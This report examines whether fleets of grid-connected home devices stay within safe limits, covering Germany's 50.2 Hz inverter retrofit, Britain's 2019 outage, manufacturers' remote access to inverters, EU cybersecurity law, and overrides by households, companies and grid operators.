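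Other limits exist only as numbers stored in the inverter. For example, an export cap might limit the power a home sends to the grid to 5 kilowatts, even when its panels produce 8.

| Limit | What it restricts | Can software change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware rating | The most power the device can draw or supply | No, though installers can set some devices to a lower maximum |
| Main fuse and supply cable | The power flowing in or out of the whole house | No |
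| Battery capacity | How long the battery can run | No |
| Export cap | Power sent into the street | Usually |
| Ramp rate | How fast the device changes its output | Usually |
| Voltage and frequency settings | When the inverter reduces its output or disconnects | Usually |

Technical standards specify many of these settings: IEEE 1547 in North America, AS/NZS 4777.2 in Australia and New Zealand, and EN 50549 in Europe. Under the European standard, an inverter must keep running while the grid's frequency is between 47.5 and 51.5 Hz and disconnect outside that range, according to *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, a study by the consultancy DNV for the solar industry's trade body, SolarPower Europe. The study notes that the settings can be changed on site or remotely.

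Inverter settings have to balance local safety against the stability of the whole grid. If a storm brings down a power line, an inverter that keeps feeding it could kill a repair worker, so inverters must disconnect when they detect that they have lost the main grid. But a very sensitive setting can also disconnect them during a brief disturbance, just when the grid may need their power. Because the whole grid has one frequency, a frequency setting can disconnect every inverter that uses it at once.

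### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

Until April 2011, generators on Germany's low-voltage networks had to disconnect when the frequency passed 50.2 Hz. A high frequency means supply exceeds demand, so switching off one rooftop solar system helps slightly. The rule came from a time when small generators hardly mattered, as explained in *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011) by VDE/FNN, the German electrical engineering association's forum on grid technology.

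By 2011, the rule covered so many solar panels that it had become dangerous. If the frequency reached 50.2 Hz on a sunny day, about 9 GW could shut down abruptly, while reserves across the connected European grid could cover only 3 GW, according to the German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*. A small surplus of power could therefore have become a shortage three times as large as the reserve. The ρ in the correlation formula would have been close to 1, because every inverter was comparing the same frequency with the same threshold.

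German engineers found the hazard before it caused an accident, and nobody had broken a rule. VDE/FNN stressed that installers had always set the inverters to the requirements in force at the time. It also said that the frequency had never reached 50.2 Hz in normal operation and was unlikely to.

### Changing hundreds of thousands of inverters

The new rule replaced the sudden disconnection with a gradual reduction in output. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018), a study for the economics ministry, models output as falling linearly from full to zero over a rise of 2.5 Hz. At 50.3 Hz, 0.1 Hz above the point where the reduction starts, an inverter would cut its output by 4%. For 9 GW of solar power, the cut would be 360 MW instead of the full 9,000 MW.

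Older inverters were harder to fix. The text of the ordinance, in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung zum Erlass der Systemstabilitätsverordnung und zur Änderung der Anreizregulierungsverordnung* (2012), told network companies what to do for each inverter on the low-voltage network:

1. Apply the new standard in full, if the inverter can support it.
2. If that would mean replacing the inverter, apply an older version of the gradual reduction.
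3. If that too would mean replacing it, keep the sudden disconnection but move it to an assigned frequency between 50.25 and 51 Hz.
4. If even that is impossible, leave the inverter alone.

For the third group, the ordinance required the affected capacity in each control area to be spread evenly across 16 disconnection frequencies, 0.05 Hz apart. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) estimated that about 5 GW would need this treatment. Each inverter would still disconnect abruptly, but the fleet would shut down in steps of roughly 310 MW.

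This solution needed someone to look at the whole fleet. A standard that gives every inverter the same threshold cannot spread the thresholds out, and an installer working on one roof cannot know which frequency the fleet lacks.

Most of the changes involved new software or settings, but electricians usually had to visit the site. In 2011, remote maintenance was mostly available for systems well above 100 kilowatts. Grid operators and the solar industry jointly commissioned the study behind both VDE/FNN documents. The study estimated that changing about 315,000 systems would take three to four years and cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system.

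The ordinance took effect on 26 July 2012, according to *Systemstabilitätsverordnung in Kraft getreten* (2012), a notice from the utilities' association BDEW. It set deadlines of August 2013 for systems above 100 kilowatts, May 2014 for those above 30, and December 2014 for those above 10. Network companies could recover half of their extra costs through grid fees, so electricity customers paid for much of the correction.

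The work ran late. In August 2014, pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) attributed the delay to the number of parties involved, including network companies, owners, installers and manufacturers. Döring and colleagues report that the 50.2 Hz work was complete by the end of 2018 and covered about 500,000 systems totalling 14.5 GW. That is more than the 2011 estimate, probably because the ordinance also covered later systems, some older large ones and those on medium-voltage networks.

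Germany exempted low-voltage systems of 10 kilowatts or less, which included most rooftop systems on single-family homes. The biggest part of the problem came from systems on larger roofs, such as those of farms and businesses, so the case is evidence about small generators in general.

### The risk that remained

Some old settings remained after the retrofit. Döring and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2018, the remaining low-voltage systems with risky settings could feed at most 2.65 to 3.35 GW into the grid at once. The estimate is a range because nobody could confirm the settings of some systems. European grid operators had set a target of 3.16 GW for Germany.

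One simulation covered the failure of an export cable that left the continental European grid with 2 GW too much power. In a deliberately extreme case, with low demand and strong sunshine, the frequency reached 50.2 Hz and almost 6 GW of small generation switched off. The frequency then fell and triggered other generators' low-frequency settings. Within 12 seconds of the cable failure, the frequency was below 49.5 Hz, and only disconnecting customers could have saved the grid.

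The researchers considered this sequence unlikely and judged the danger from high-frequency settings to be small. Demand is usually lowest at night, when solar panels produce nothing, and the hourly data contained no period when demand was low and output from the risky systems was high.

Low frequency was a greater concern. A second German programme, which began in 2015, covered wind, biomass and other plants that disconnected at 49.5 Hz. But many other countries had similar plants and no plan to change them. For more than 300 hours a year, a sudden loss of 3 GW could have led to customers being disconnected automatically somewhere in continental Europe. An extra 500 MW of fast reserve would have cut this to fewer than 30 hours.

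By 2018 only Germany and Italy had completed or largely completed inverter retrofit programmes, though Portugal had started one. France, Belgium and Czechia preferred to let old inverters wear out, which takes 10 to 20 years. European grid operators planned to make countries with delayed retrofits hold 750 MW of additional reserve against high frequency, so settings chosen at installation can commit operators to years of extra spending.

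The German case supports the accumulation argument in one respect. Regulators approved a rule for each unit, and the total became dangerous without anyone approving it. But no company gained control of the 9 GW, and regulators fixed the rule before an accident happened, though the correction took longer than planned.

### Britain's small generators on 9 August 2019

Britain found out about its sensitive settings during a power cut. At 4.52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Equipment cleared the fault within a tenth of a second, but small generators on the local networks began to switch off. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) reconstructs their losses in stages:

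| What triggered the loss | Small generation lost | Failures at large plants around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage disturbance from the lightning | About 150 MW | 737 MW at the Hornsea wind farm and 244 MW at Little Barford power station |
| Frequency falling faster than 0.125 Hz a second | 350 to 430 MW | None |
| Frequency reaching 49 Hz | At least 200 MW | 210 MW at Little Barford |
| Probably the automatic disconnection of customers at 48.8 Hz | About 550 MW | 187 MW at Little Barford |

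The settings in the first two rows are meant to switch off a generator that has lost its connection to the main grid. On 9 August the generators still had that connection, so they switched off unnecessarily. Their loss made the frequency fall further, which triggered the next group.

Ofgem estimates that Britain lost a total of 1,300 to 1,500 MW of small generation. The two large plants, Hornsea and Little Barford, lost 1,378 MW between them, so the small generators may have contributed more to the shortage. The system operator was holding enough backup for a loss of 1,000 MW.

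The last row also shows how small generators can weaken an emergency measure. Local networks disconnected 892 MW of demand, but demand on the national network fell by only about 350 MW. Ofgem attributes the difference to the loss of additional generation at the same time, for reasons it could not fully explain.

The operator was already planning around these settings before the lightning struck. That day it had limited the combined output of three power stations near Saltend, in Yorkshire, to 969 MW, because it feared that suddenly losing more than that would make the frequency fall fast enough to switch off small generators. The small generators' protection settings were therefore limiting how much three large power stations could produce, though nobody had decided that they should.

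These generators varied in size, with some above 5 MW, and the report does not give the number on homes. The event is strong evidence that shared settings can turn a manageable failure into a power cut, but it provides little evidence about home batteries, which were rare in Britain in 2019.

### Whether inverters have the settings they should

Standards limit a device only if someone applies them. Britain had changed its rules years before the power cut. From August 2010, generators above 5 MW could have a low-frequency threshold of 47 Hz, and the settings for fast frequency changes should have been updated in 2014. Ofgem found signs that some owners had never updated their settings.

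It also received information that manufacturers had given some inverters internal settings that neither the owner nor the local network company knew about. An owner could have followed every instruction and still had a generator that switched off at 49 Hz. Network companies could not check afterwards, because most did not monitor small generators in real time. Ofgem recommended a review of the rules, including whether smaller generators should need a licence. E3C, the British government's energy emergencies committee, called for a review of whether the owners of these generators understood and followed the technical code.

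Australia has better evidence about homes. AEMO reported in 2023 that fewer than half of the small inverters installed in early 2022 had the settings required by the latest version of AS/NZS 4777.2. The inverters could meet the standard, but installers had often selected older settings from a menu. Compliance improved after manufacturers simplified the menus and corrected some inverters remotely.

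A laboratory certificate therefore shows what an inverter can do but not how an installer has set it up. If thousands of installers leave the same outdated option selected, their customers' inverters will all have the same wrong setting, and the errors won't cancel out. For this reason, Döring and colleagues recommended regular spot checks of inverters in Germany, whether or not they had gone through the retrofit.

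### Remote updates can fix a fleet or break it

Hawaii solved a problem like Germany's much faster. In early 2015, its utility, Hawaiian Electric, was worried that rooftop solar would disconnect during a disturbance and make it worse. Enphase, which had made a large share of the state's home inverters, sent new settings over the internet to about 800,000 of them in roughly a day, without anyone having to climb onto a roof. These were microinverters, each serving a single panel, so their total capacity was far below Germany's 9 GW.

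The same connection could deliver a bad setting just as quickly. A manufacturer who enters the wrong frequency in an update can affect every inverter online, instead of the one house an electrician's mistake would affect. The update would make the inverters' behavior more correlated overnight, even if each one stayed within its hardware rating.

A manufacturer can reduce the risk from an honest mistake by updating a small group of devices first and waiting to see how they behave. This offers less protection against deliberate harm by someone inside the company or someone who has taken over its systems. Britain's planned load control licence would not necessarily cover such updates.

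Cutting off remote access to inverters would remove the danger, but also the benefits. Faulty settings would remain until an electrician visited, security flaws would go unpatched, and virtual power plants would lose contact with their batteries. Limiting who may send an update and how many devices it can reach at once would preserve more of these benefits.

### How much manufacturers can reach

DNV concluded in a study for SolarPower Europe that a targeted compromise of 3 GW of solar capacity could significantly affect Europe's grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers control well over that amount.

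The study uses each company's inverter shipments to Europe between 2015 and 2023 to estimate how much capacity it can access. Huawei shipped 114 GW, followed by Sungrow with 54 GW and Germany's SMA with 30 GW. DNV assumes that manufacturers can access 70% of their inverters. On that assumption, seven companies have access to more than 10 GW and 13 have access to more than 5 GW. pv Europe's *KRITIS in the EU spotlight as cybersecurity focus sharpens* names the seven as Huawei, Sungrow, SMA, SolarEdge, GoodWe, Fronius and Growatt.

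These counts are approximate. The study's rounded figures give six companies above 10 GW and 12 above 5 GW. Growatt falls below 10 GW because 70% of the roughly 13 GW it shipped is about 9 GW.

The estimates of access may also be too high. DNV notes that manufacturers usually have no direct access to large solar farms in operation, though they still supply updates. Rooftops account for 65% of Europe's solar capacity. If Huawei's sales followed that split, and 70% of its rooftop inverters were online, it could reach about 52 GW directly instead of 80 GW. That is still 17 times the study's threshold. But DNV thinks more than 90% of small systems are probably online, which would raise the figure.

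The 3 GW threshold is harder to assess. It matches the sudden loss that continental Europe's reserves are meant to cover, and the study describes the grid as "quite resilient" to losses of generation. When two French nuclear plants failed together in 2023, removing 2.66 GW, the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz. DNV was more concerned about sudden changes in voltage, which could make other equipment disconnect. It withheld the detailed results for security reasons, so outsiders can't check how likely such a cascade is or what conditions it requires.

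The amount of power that a threshold in installed capacity represents also varies with the time of day. At night, 3 GW of inverters attached only to solar panels have almost no output to withdraw, but batteries could still be supplying or drawing power.

### Who is warning, and what they want

SolarPower Europe represents the solar industry, and its *New report* (2025) says the study had technical input from the European Inverter Forum. The industry has an interest in showing that its products are safe to connect and in helping to write the rules for them. The study recommends solar-specific security standards and limits on remote control from outside the EU. Companies from countries with comparable protection could keep their access, and others could seek approval for their security arrangements.

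ESMC (2025), a trade body for European solar manufacturers, proposes that Europe stop high-risk suppliers from keeping their inverters online and consider banning them from the grid altogether. Its members compete with Huawei and Sungrow and would gain sales from a ban.

ESMC also overstates DNV's figures. It cites the study for the claim that Huawei and Sungrow already control remote access to 168 GW, but that is the total capacity the two companies shipped, including large solar farms and systems that may be offline. Under DNV's own 70% assumption, the figure would be about 118 GW.

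ESMC's secretary general, Christoph Podewils, gave a higher threshold than DNV's 3 GW. He said that controlling roughly 10 GW would be enough to cause major disruption, according to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), but he gave no calculation. The two figures need not conflict, because DNV's refers to a targeted compromise with "significant implications", which may be less severe than the disruption Podewils had in mind.

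None of this has happened on the scale that either organisation fears. DW reported in May 2026 that there was no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. DNV found a year earlier that attacks on solar power had been limited, and much less serious than those on utilities and grid operators. Reuters reported in 2025 that American officials had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, but that is evidence only of possible access. Manufacturers are able to control many inverters at once, but there is little evidence that any of them would.

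### The gap in European law

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical infrastructure, places most duties on the operators of important facilities. That works for a large solar farm with a professional operator. A household is formally the operator of its rooftop solar system, but it lacks the expertise to secure an inverter and has no say over the manufacturer's servers. The manufacturer can remotely access gigawatts of these small systems without counting as the operator of any of them.

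The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to digital products sold in the EU, closes part of this gap. Its reporting duties were due to start in September 2026, and its security requirements apply from December 2027. But DNV found that the act places home solar equipment in the default category, which requires no independent audit, and does not fully cover the cloud services behind the product. The act also sets security requirements for each product separately, so it does not address whether one company should be able to switch off 50 GW of inverters.

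SolarPower Europe wants the EU to use the Network Code on Cybersecurity to regulate anyone who can remotely control more than a critical threshold of capacity. The threshold would apply to the combined capacity of all the devices a company can control, not to each device, much like the 300 MW threshold Britain plans. But the British threshold applies to companies that hold a load control licence, while the European proposal would also cover manufacturers that have remote access to devices but do not schedule them.

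The EU took a narrower step on 4 May 2026, when the European Commission confirmed that buyers could no longer use money it manages directly to purchase Chinese-made inverters. The restriction also covers institutions such as the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. National governments can still buy the inverters with their own money, and existing ones can keep operating. Chinese companies supply about 80% of new systems in Europe, by ESMC's estimate, so most purchases will probably continue. The Commission has also proposed changes to the Cybersecurity Act that would give it more power to keep Chinese companies out of critical infrastructure.

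The funding ban does not address the inverters that already worry the Commission. It also sorts suppliers by country, which matters for deliberate misuse because a government may be able to force a company to act. But a faulty update from a European manufacturer could disconnect a fleet of inverters just as effectively. Lithuania has addressed access more directly. According to DNV, it asks high-risk companies to leave remote maintenance and updates to third parties, which would keep the equipment in place but remove the manufacturer's control.

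### The same limits on many more devices

With the right settings, a large fleet of devices can help stabilise the grid. pv Europe reports that all batteries installed in Germany since May 2019 support the grid at both high and low frequency, with a stabilising effect of more than 10 GW. The German solar industry's association argues that existing precautions and new legal reforms prevent blackouts on sunny days, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*. The association has an interest in that conclusion, but the completed retrofit supports it on frequency settings.

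Device limits are well suited to frequency, because every inverter can measure it and engineers can decide in advance how the whole fleet should respond. They don't stop many devices from responding at once to a tariff or a company's instruction. When 100,000 car chargers add 700 MW at the start of a cheap rate, each one stays within its rating, its home's fuse and every voltage and frequency setting.

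British rules spread out that jump by requiring new home chargers to wait for a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they respond. Demand would then rise by about 70 MW a minute, but after ten minutes it would still be 700 MW higher. As with Germany's staggered frequencies, the devices behave differently only because someone considered the fleet as a whole and wrote a rule requiring it, and a remote update could remove that difference.

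Device limits apply to each unit separately, so they don't restrict how many devices people buy. Germany connected 16 GW of new solar capacity in 2024, taking its total above 100 GW, according to *The challenge of solar peaks* (2025) by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German energy regulator. The capacity added that year was more than the entire 50.2 Hz programme had to correct. Even if every inverter obeys its limits, the inverters can still act together unless someone designs the limits to prevent it.

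## Whether anyone can stop the devices: overrides by households, companies and operators

If market rules and device limits don't contain a fleet, someone has to stop it while it is running. Households, the companies that control the devices and the system operator each have some way to do this. People who think control stays bounded treat these overrides as the last safeguard.

The protection an override gives depends on whether the people who hold it know when to use it, how quickly it works, how many devices it reaches, and whether it still works if the fault is in the servers or connections that normally control the devices.

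### How often households override

Most of the evidence comes from thermostats. Ontario's system operator, the IESO, runs a programme called Peak Perks, which raises the temperature setting in enrolled homes for three hours on hot afternoons so that air conditioners use less power. The IESO tells householders they can opt out through an app, a web browser or the thermostat itself. *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) uses a randomised trial to measure the programme's 2024 results.

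Other figures come from smaller or less independent sources. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues) cites an earlier study of California's thermostats. NRECA's *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021) reports on a pilot by American electricity cooperatives, and Business Wire carries results from the thermostat maker ecobee. Unitil's *2019 Residential Energy Storage Demand Response Demonstration Evaluation* covers a Massachusetts battery programme that, judging by its output, had about 25 units. *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (Ramakrishnan, Hagerty and colleagues, 2026) studied 58 drivers in Washington State for EnergyHub, whose software scheduled the charging.

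| Source | Devices | How often households overrode the software |
|---|---|---|
| Huston and colleagues | About 139,000 thermostats in Ontario | 14% to 33% per event |
| Bourg and colleagues | Thermostats in California, 2019 | 14.8% over the season |
| NRECA | Thermostats in a cooperative pilot | 13% in summer events, 6% in winter |
| Business Wire | 143,000 ecobee thermostats | 73% took part on average |
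| Unitil | About 25 home batteries | 94% of customers never opted out |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | 58 electric cars | 2.3 charging sessions a month per driver |

The rates are hard to compare because the programmes count overrides differently and reward people for not using them. The Washington drivers received $10 for each month they overrode three sessions or fewer. Bourg and colleagues add that utilities routinely remove customers who opt out often, which makes the remaining customers look more willing than households in general.

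In an Australian charging trial, AGL (2023) found that customers accepted control if they could opt out, and that they rarely opted out. Opinion Dynamics' *ComEd Residential Optimized Charging Pilot M&V Executive Summary* (2026) also reports few overrides among 1,292 vehicles in Illinois. But 14% of the participants surveyed had difficulty overriding the app's settings, and 23% of the vehicles left the pilot, mostly in the first couple of months. Leaving also ends the pilot's control of charging, though more slowly than an override, and some drivers left partly because they couldn't tell why their cars charged when they did.

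### One household cannot correct a fleet

Many people seem to override the software without knowing it. In a survey of 156 Ontario participants, only 2% of those with Nest thermostats and 18% of those with ecobee thermostats remembered opting out, although the programme recorded far higher rates at most events. People probably felt hot and turned the temperature down, which counts as opting out. The Washington drivers often didn't realise they had opted out either. In some cases, a timer in the car or charger had conflicted with EnergyHub's schedule.

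The effort needed to override a device also matters. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment, found that households with fully automated devices cut their electricity use five times as much as those that had to act themselves. People who won't take a small step to save electricity probably won't often take one to cancel a device's schedule.

A household can override a device quickly, and doesn't always need the company's servers to do it. A driver can unplug a car even if the app has failed. But the driver knows only whether the car is charging, not whether the grid is in trouble. If a faulty instruction started 100,000 chargers at two in the morning and added 700 MW of demand, each driver who woke up and unplugged would remove 7 kW. Even if a third of the drivers did so, about the highest override rate in Ontario, roughly 470 MW would remain.

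Household overrides can also rise together when the operator needs them to stay low. In Ontario, hotter weather led more people to opt out on the same days, when the grid was more likely to need the reduction. The programme still achieved its largest cut, 101 MW, on one of the hottest event days, because air conditioners were using more power that could be cut. Operators can plan for some overrides, and Utility Dive reports that the models used in thermostat programmes now allow for them.

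### Colorado's locked thermostats

On 30 August 2022, the Colorado utility Xcel Energy prevented about 22,000 customers from changing their thermostats for several hours. An unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. One customer's thermostat was locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and others reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C), according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*.

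The customers had joined a voluntary programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. They could normally override Xcel's changes, but not during an "energy emergency" (Washington Examiner, *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’*, 2022). Xcel had never before used the lock in the programme's six years, and the customer with the locked thermostat told Denver7 he had no idea it was possible. Boston 25 News puts the programme's entire membership at 22,000, so the lock probably applied to everyone enrolled. Those customers were less than 2% of Xcel's 1.3 million electricity customers in the state.

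Locking the thermostats probably did little to reduce Xcel's demand further. At Ontario's measured average of 0.59 kW per thermostat, 22,000 homes would cut demand by about 13 MW. That average already includes people who opted out, so preventing overrides might have cut a few more megawatts.

A household's ability to override can depend on a contract and a software setting, as it did in Colorado. A customer there could still have switched off the air conditioner at the fuse box, but that would have made the house hotter. Under Ontario's terms, participants can opt out at any time by adjusting the thermostat, according to IESO. But Bourg and colleagues found that one of the two thermostat brands in their trials let programme operators block overrides, though the researchers did not use that option.

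### What companies can stop

A company can override many more devices than a household can, because it can send one instruction to its whole fleet. The company may also be the first to notice a fault, if devices report back. But the instruction usually has to go through the same servers as the command that caused the problem. In the trials that Bourg and colleagues describe, the controlling company sent its requests to the thermostat maker's servers, which relayed them to the homes. Thermostats that had lost their Wi-Fi connection generally didn't respond.

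A device without a connection can still stop by itself if its instruction includes an end time, but it may carry on if it has to wait for a second message. For one programme in California, Tesla says that a home battery discharges until the event ends, the charge falls to a reserve level or the customer opts out. The reserve level limits the damage from a fault. A battery with 10 kilowatt-hours above its reserve, discharging at 5 kilowatts, would stop within two hours. The conditions do not mention a lost connection, and it is unclear whether anyone at Tesla supervises each event as it runs.

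In the Washington trial, about 5% of charging happened during the expensive hours that the software was meant to avoid. Drivers' overrides caused 42% of those sessions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the rest to problems such as late data and errors. A company's stop instruction might miss some cars for the same reasons, though it would probably remove most of the load.

In the Illinois pilot, many cars had timers that started them charging between one and two in the morning, and the scheduling software generally failed to reduce the resulting peak. A two-week experiment moved the peak but did not spread it out. The utility had separately advised customers on its hourly tariff to charge between one and five, which may have helped create the peak.

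Bourg and colleagues also describe a control scheme that failed in a trial of a few dozen homes. In spring 2025 they changed thermostat settings every hour to follow prices more closely, and participants received up to seven notices in one control period. No thermostat completed all its instructions on any test day. The researchers blame the frequent changes, which probably tired and annoyed people. Because the trial was small and the fault was in the scheme's design, it is weak evidence of what a software fault would do in a large fleet. The failure was fairly harmless because the thermostats stopped following the program.

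Stopping a large fleet can itself disturb the grid. California's home batteries supplied 535 MW during a two-hour test in July 2025. Hledik, Peters and Lohiya (2025) analysed the test for Tesla and Sunrun in *Assessing VPP Performance*. More than 100,000 batteries took part, according to Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun’s massive California VPP test*. If the companies had stopped them all in the same second because of a fault, the grid would have lost as much power as a mid-sized gas plant produces, so a safe stop would have to happen in stages.

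Even ordinary events raise demand before they start and after they end. In Ontario, Peak Perks cools homes in advance, which raised demand by 0.546 kW per thermostat in the hour before each event. Demand was also 0.173 kW per thermostat higher in the hour afterwards. Across the average 2024 fleet, these increases come to about 76 MW before and 24 MW after.

### What the system operator can stop

System operators have several ways to respond, and they differ in how much they rely on the companies:

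| Operator's action | What it reaches | Does it need the company's systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing a fleet in dispatch | Enrolled devices | Yes |
| Using reserve | The imbalance, but not the devices that caused it | No, unless the fleet also supplies the reserve |
| Switching off home solar | Systems with a remote connection | Often needs the manufacturer or another agent |
| Disconnecting customers | Everything on a local circuit | No |

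Reserve is the least disruptive independent response. It can offset a surge from car chargers within seconds, before anyone knows the cause. But reserve runs out, and home batteries now supply some of it. In an Australian trial of virtual power plants with more than 5,000 customers, companies prioritized staying available for the frequency markets, according to AEMO's *Consumers’ solar and batteries help stabilise the grid during minimum demand record*. If one server fault made a fleet malfunction and stopped it from providing reserve, the operator would lose some of its reserve when it needed it. Batteries that measure the frequency themselves might still respond.

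Operators can also switch off home solar when there is too much power. On 14 March 2021, demand in South Australia fell to 358 MW, and the grid operator, AEMO, ordered it kept above 400 MW for an hour. In response, the transmission company curtailed solar systems, including some on homes (pv magazine, *South Australian rooftop solar switched off in search for stability*, 2021). In December 2024, AEMO asked for similar emergency authority across the eastern grid (PV Tech, *AEMO calls for ‘emergency backstop’ on Australia’s NEM*, 2024).

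AEMO usually tries gentler measures first. Energymagz's *AEMO Warns of Low Demand in Victoria* describes a notice in which AEMO forecast demand of 1,420 MW, below the 1,865 MW at which it issues its first warning. AEMO asked companies in the market to respond and said it might intervene if they didn't. Such a request works for a problem forecast in advance, but would be too slow for a fault that starts within seconds.

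### When disconnecting a district makes a shortage worse

Load shedding works without the internet or the company's cooperation, because the relays that disconnect customers measure the grid's frequency themselves. But a relay can't disconnect only a faulty charger, so everyone on the circuit loses power.

Rooftop solar can make disconnecting a district counterproductive. Suppose the grid is 100 MW short at noon. A district is using 20 MW, but its solar panels are producing 35 MW, so it sends 15 MW to the rest of the grid. If a relay disconnects the district, the grid loses those 15 MW and the shortage grows to 115 MW.

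Riesz's *Distributed PV Integration* describes how disconnecting a circuit that is exporting power makes the frequency fall faster in Australia. Disconnecting a circuit that still draws power removes less demand than it would without solar, because the homes' own panels supply part of what they use. Some solar systems also switch themselves off, which worsens the fall in frequency. A 2016 survey of manufacturers' settings suggested that 10% to 15% of Australia's installed small solar systems would disconnect when the frequency fell to 49 Hz.

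AEMO and the local network company introduced a partial remedy in South Australia in 2021. Relays there now disarm automatically when a circuit exports power, as AEMO's *Adapting and managing Under Frequency Load Shedding at times of low demand* explains. This prevents a relay from worsening the shortage, but it doesn't replace the demand the relay could once have removed. AEMO had also limited South Australia's imports from Victoria to reduce the risk of a statewide blackout if the link failed. In 2023 it examined ways to introduce automatic disarming in Victoria, including at individual homes through their smart meters.

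Home batteries could help or hinder load shedding. At noon, charging batteries absorb solar power and may turn a district that was exporting power back into one that draws from the grid. In the evening, a fleet of batteries selling power could make a district an exporter when engineers normally expect only demand.

Hidden generation can also mislead engineers when they switch circuits or restore supply after an emergency. Suppose a circuit appears to draw 3 MW because its homes use 5 MW and their panels supply 2 MW. If the panels disconnect while engineers move the circuit to another line, that line has to supply all 5 MW. ERCOT's *Distributed Energy Resources Operational Data* (2025) warns that such errors can overload equipment, and that small generators and batteries could cause large swings in voltage or frequency if they return without coordination.

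### Whether an operator can afford to stop a fleet

An operator's power to order home batteries to stop counts as control even when the operator isn't using it, as does a manufacturer's unused ability to reprogram them. Operators also rarely shut down power stations against their owners' wishes, but that doesn't mean the owners run the grid.

The opposing argument is that an operator with the power to stop a fleet may come to depend on it too much to do so. Hledik and colleagues say that using home batteries on peak days could reduce the need to build new generation in California. If planners then build less, switching off the batteries on a hot evening could leave the state short of electricity.

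An operator can stop a fleet of devices without disconnecting customers only if it has enough spare capacity at that hour to replace the fleet's output. If the fleet supplies 500 MW and the operator has another 700 MW ready, it can stop the fleet and still have 200 MW left. If it has only 300 MW ready, stopping the fleet means disconnecting customers who are using 200 MW. The same operator might have enough spare capacity at three in the morning, and it could also stop only part of the fleet.

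Whether an operator can safely stop a fleet of devices also depends on what the fleet is doing wrong. If the fleet starts charging during a shortage, stopping it helps the grid, however much the operator usually relies on it. Dependence limits the operator's ability to override the fleet mainly when the fleet is supplying power or holding down demand, and the operator distrusts it but has no replacement.

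California does not seem to have reached that point. Brattle puts the batteries' contribution during the July 2025 test at about 1.9% of the peak demand left after wind and solar. The test was planned and took place before the summer peak, so it showed how much the batteries could supply but not that the state needed them. If capacity in the largest of the programmes doubles over three years, Brattle expects it to exceed 1 GW.

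Ontario is increasing its reliance on thermostats faster. IESO's *2025 Year in Review* reports about 280,000 enrolled thermostats, twice the 2024 average, and a preliminary figure of 210.8 MW for the reduction per event. Huston and colleagues measured a reduction of 0.59 kW per thermostat in 2024, which would give about 165 MW. They also found that the metered reduction that year was only 60% of what the company running the programme had reported. An operator that relied on the company's figures could overestimate its spare capacity.

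Australian planners expect more coordination than households have so far accepted. *Low virtual power plant uptake* (Jones, 2026) reports that AEMO's 2024 plan predicted about 42% of home devices would be coordinated, while estimates of current uptake in virtual power plants are around 5% to 10%. The fleets are easier to stop for now because the grid does not yet depend on the devices that have not joined. The grid could also run short of capacity if planners build less and those households never join.

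In Colorado, Xcel needed customers' thermostats to reduce electricity use during an emergency, so it stopped customers from cancelling the reduction while keeping its own override. An operator that relied on a much larger fleet would have a stronger reason to block customers' overrides.

California's test measured how well 100,000 batteries could start on request. Testing the operator's override would require stopping a fleet in stages on an evening when power supplies are tight, with the company's main servers offline. The test would measure how many batteries stopped and how much other capacity the grid needed.
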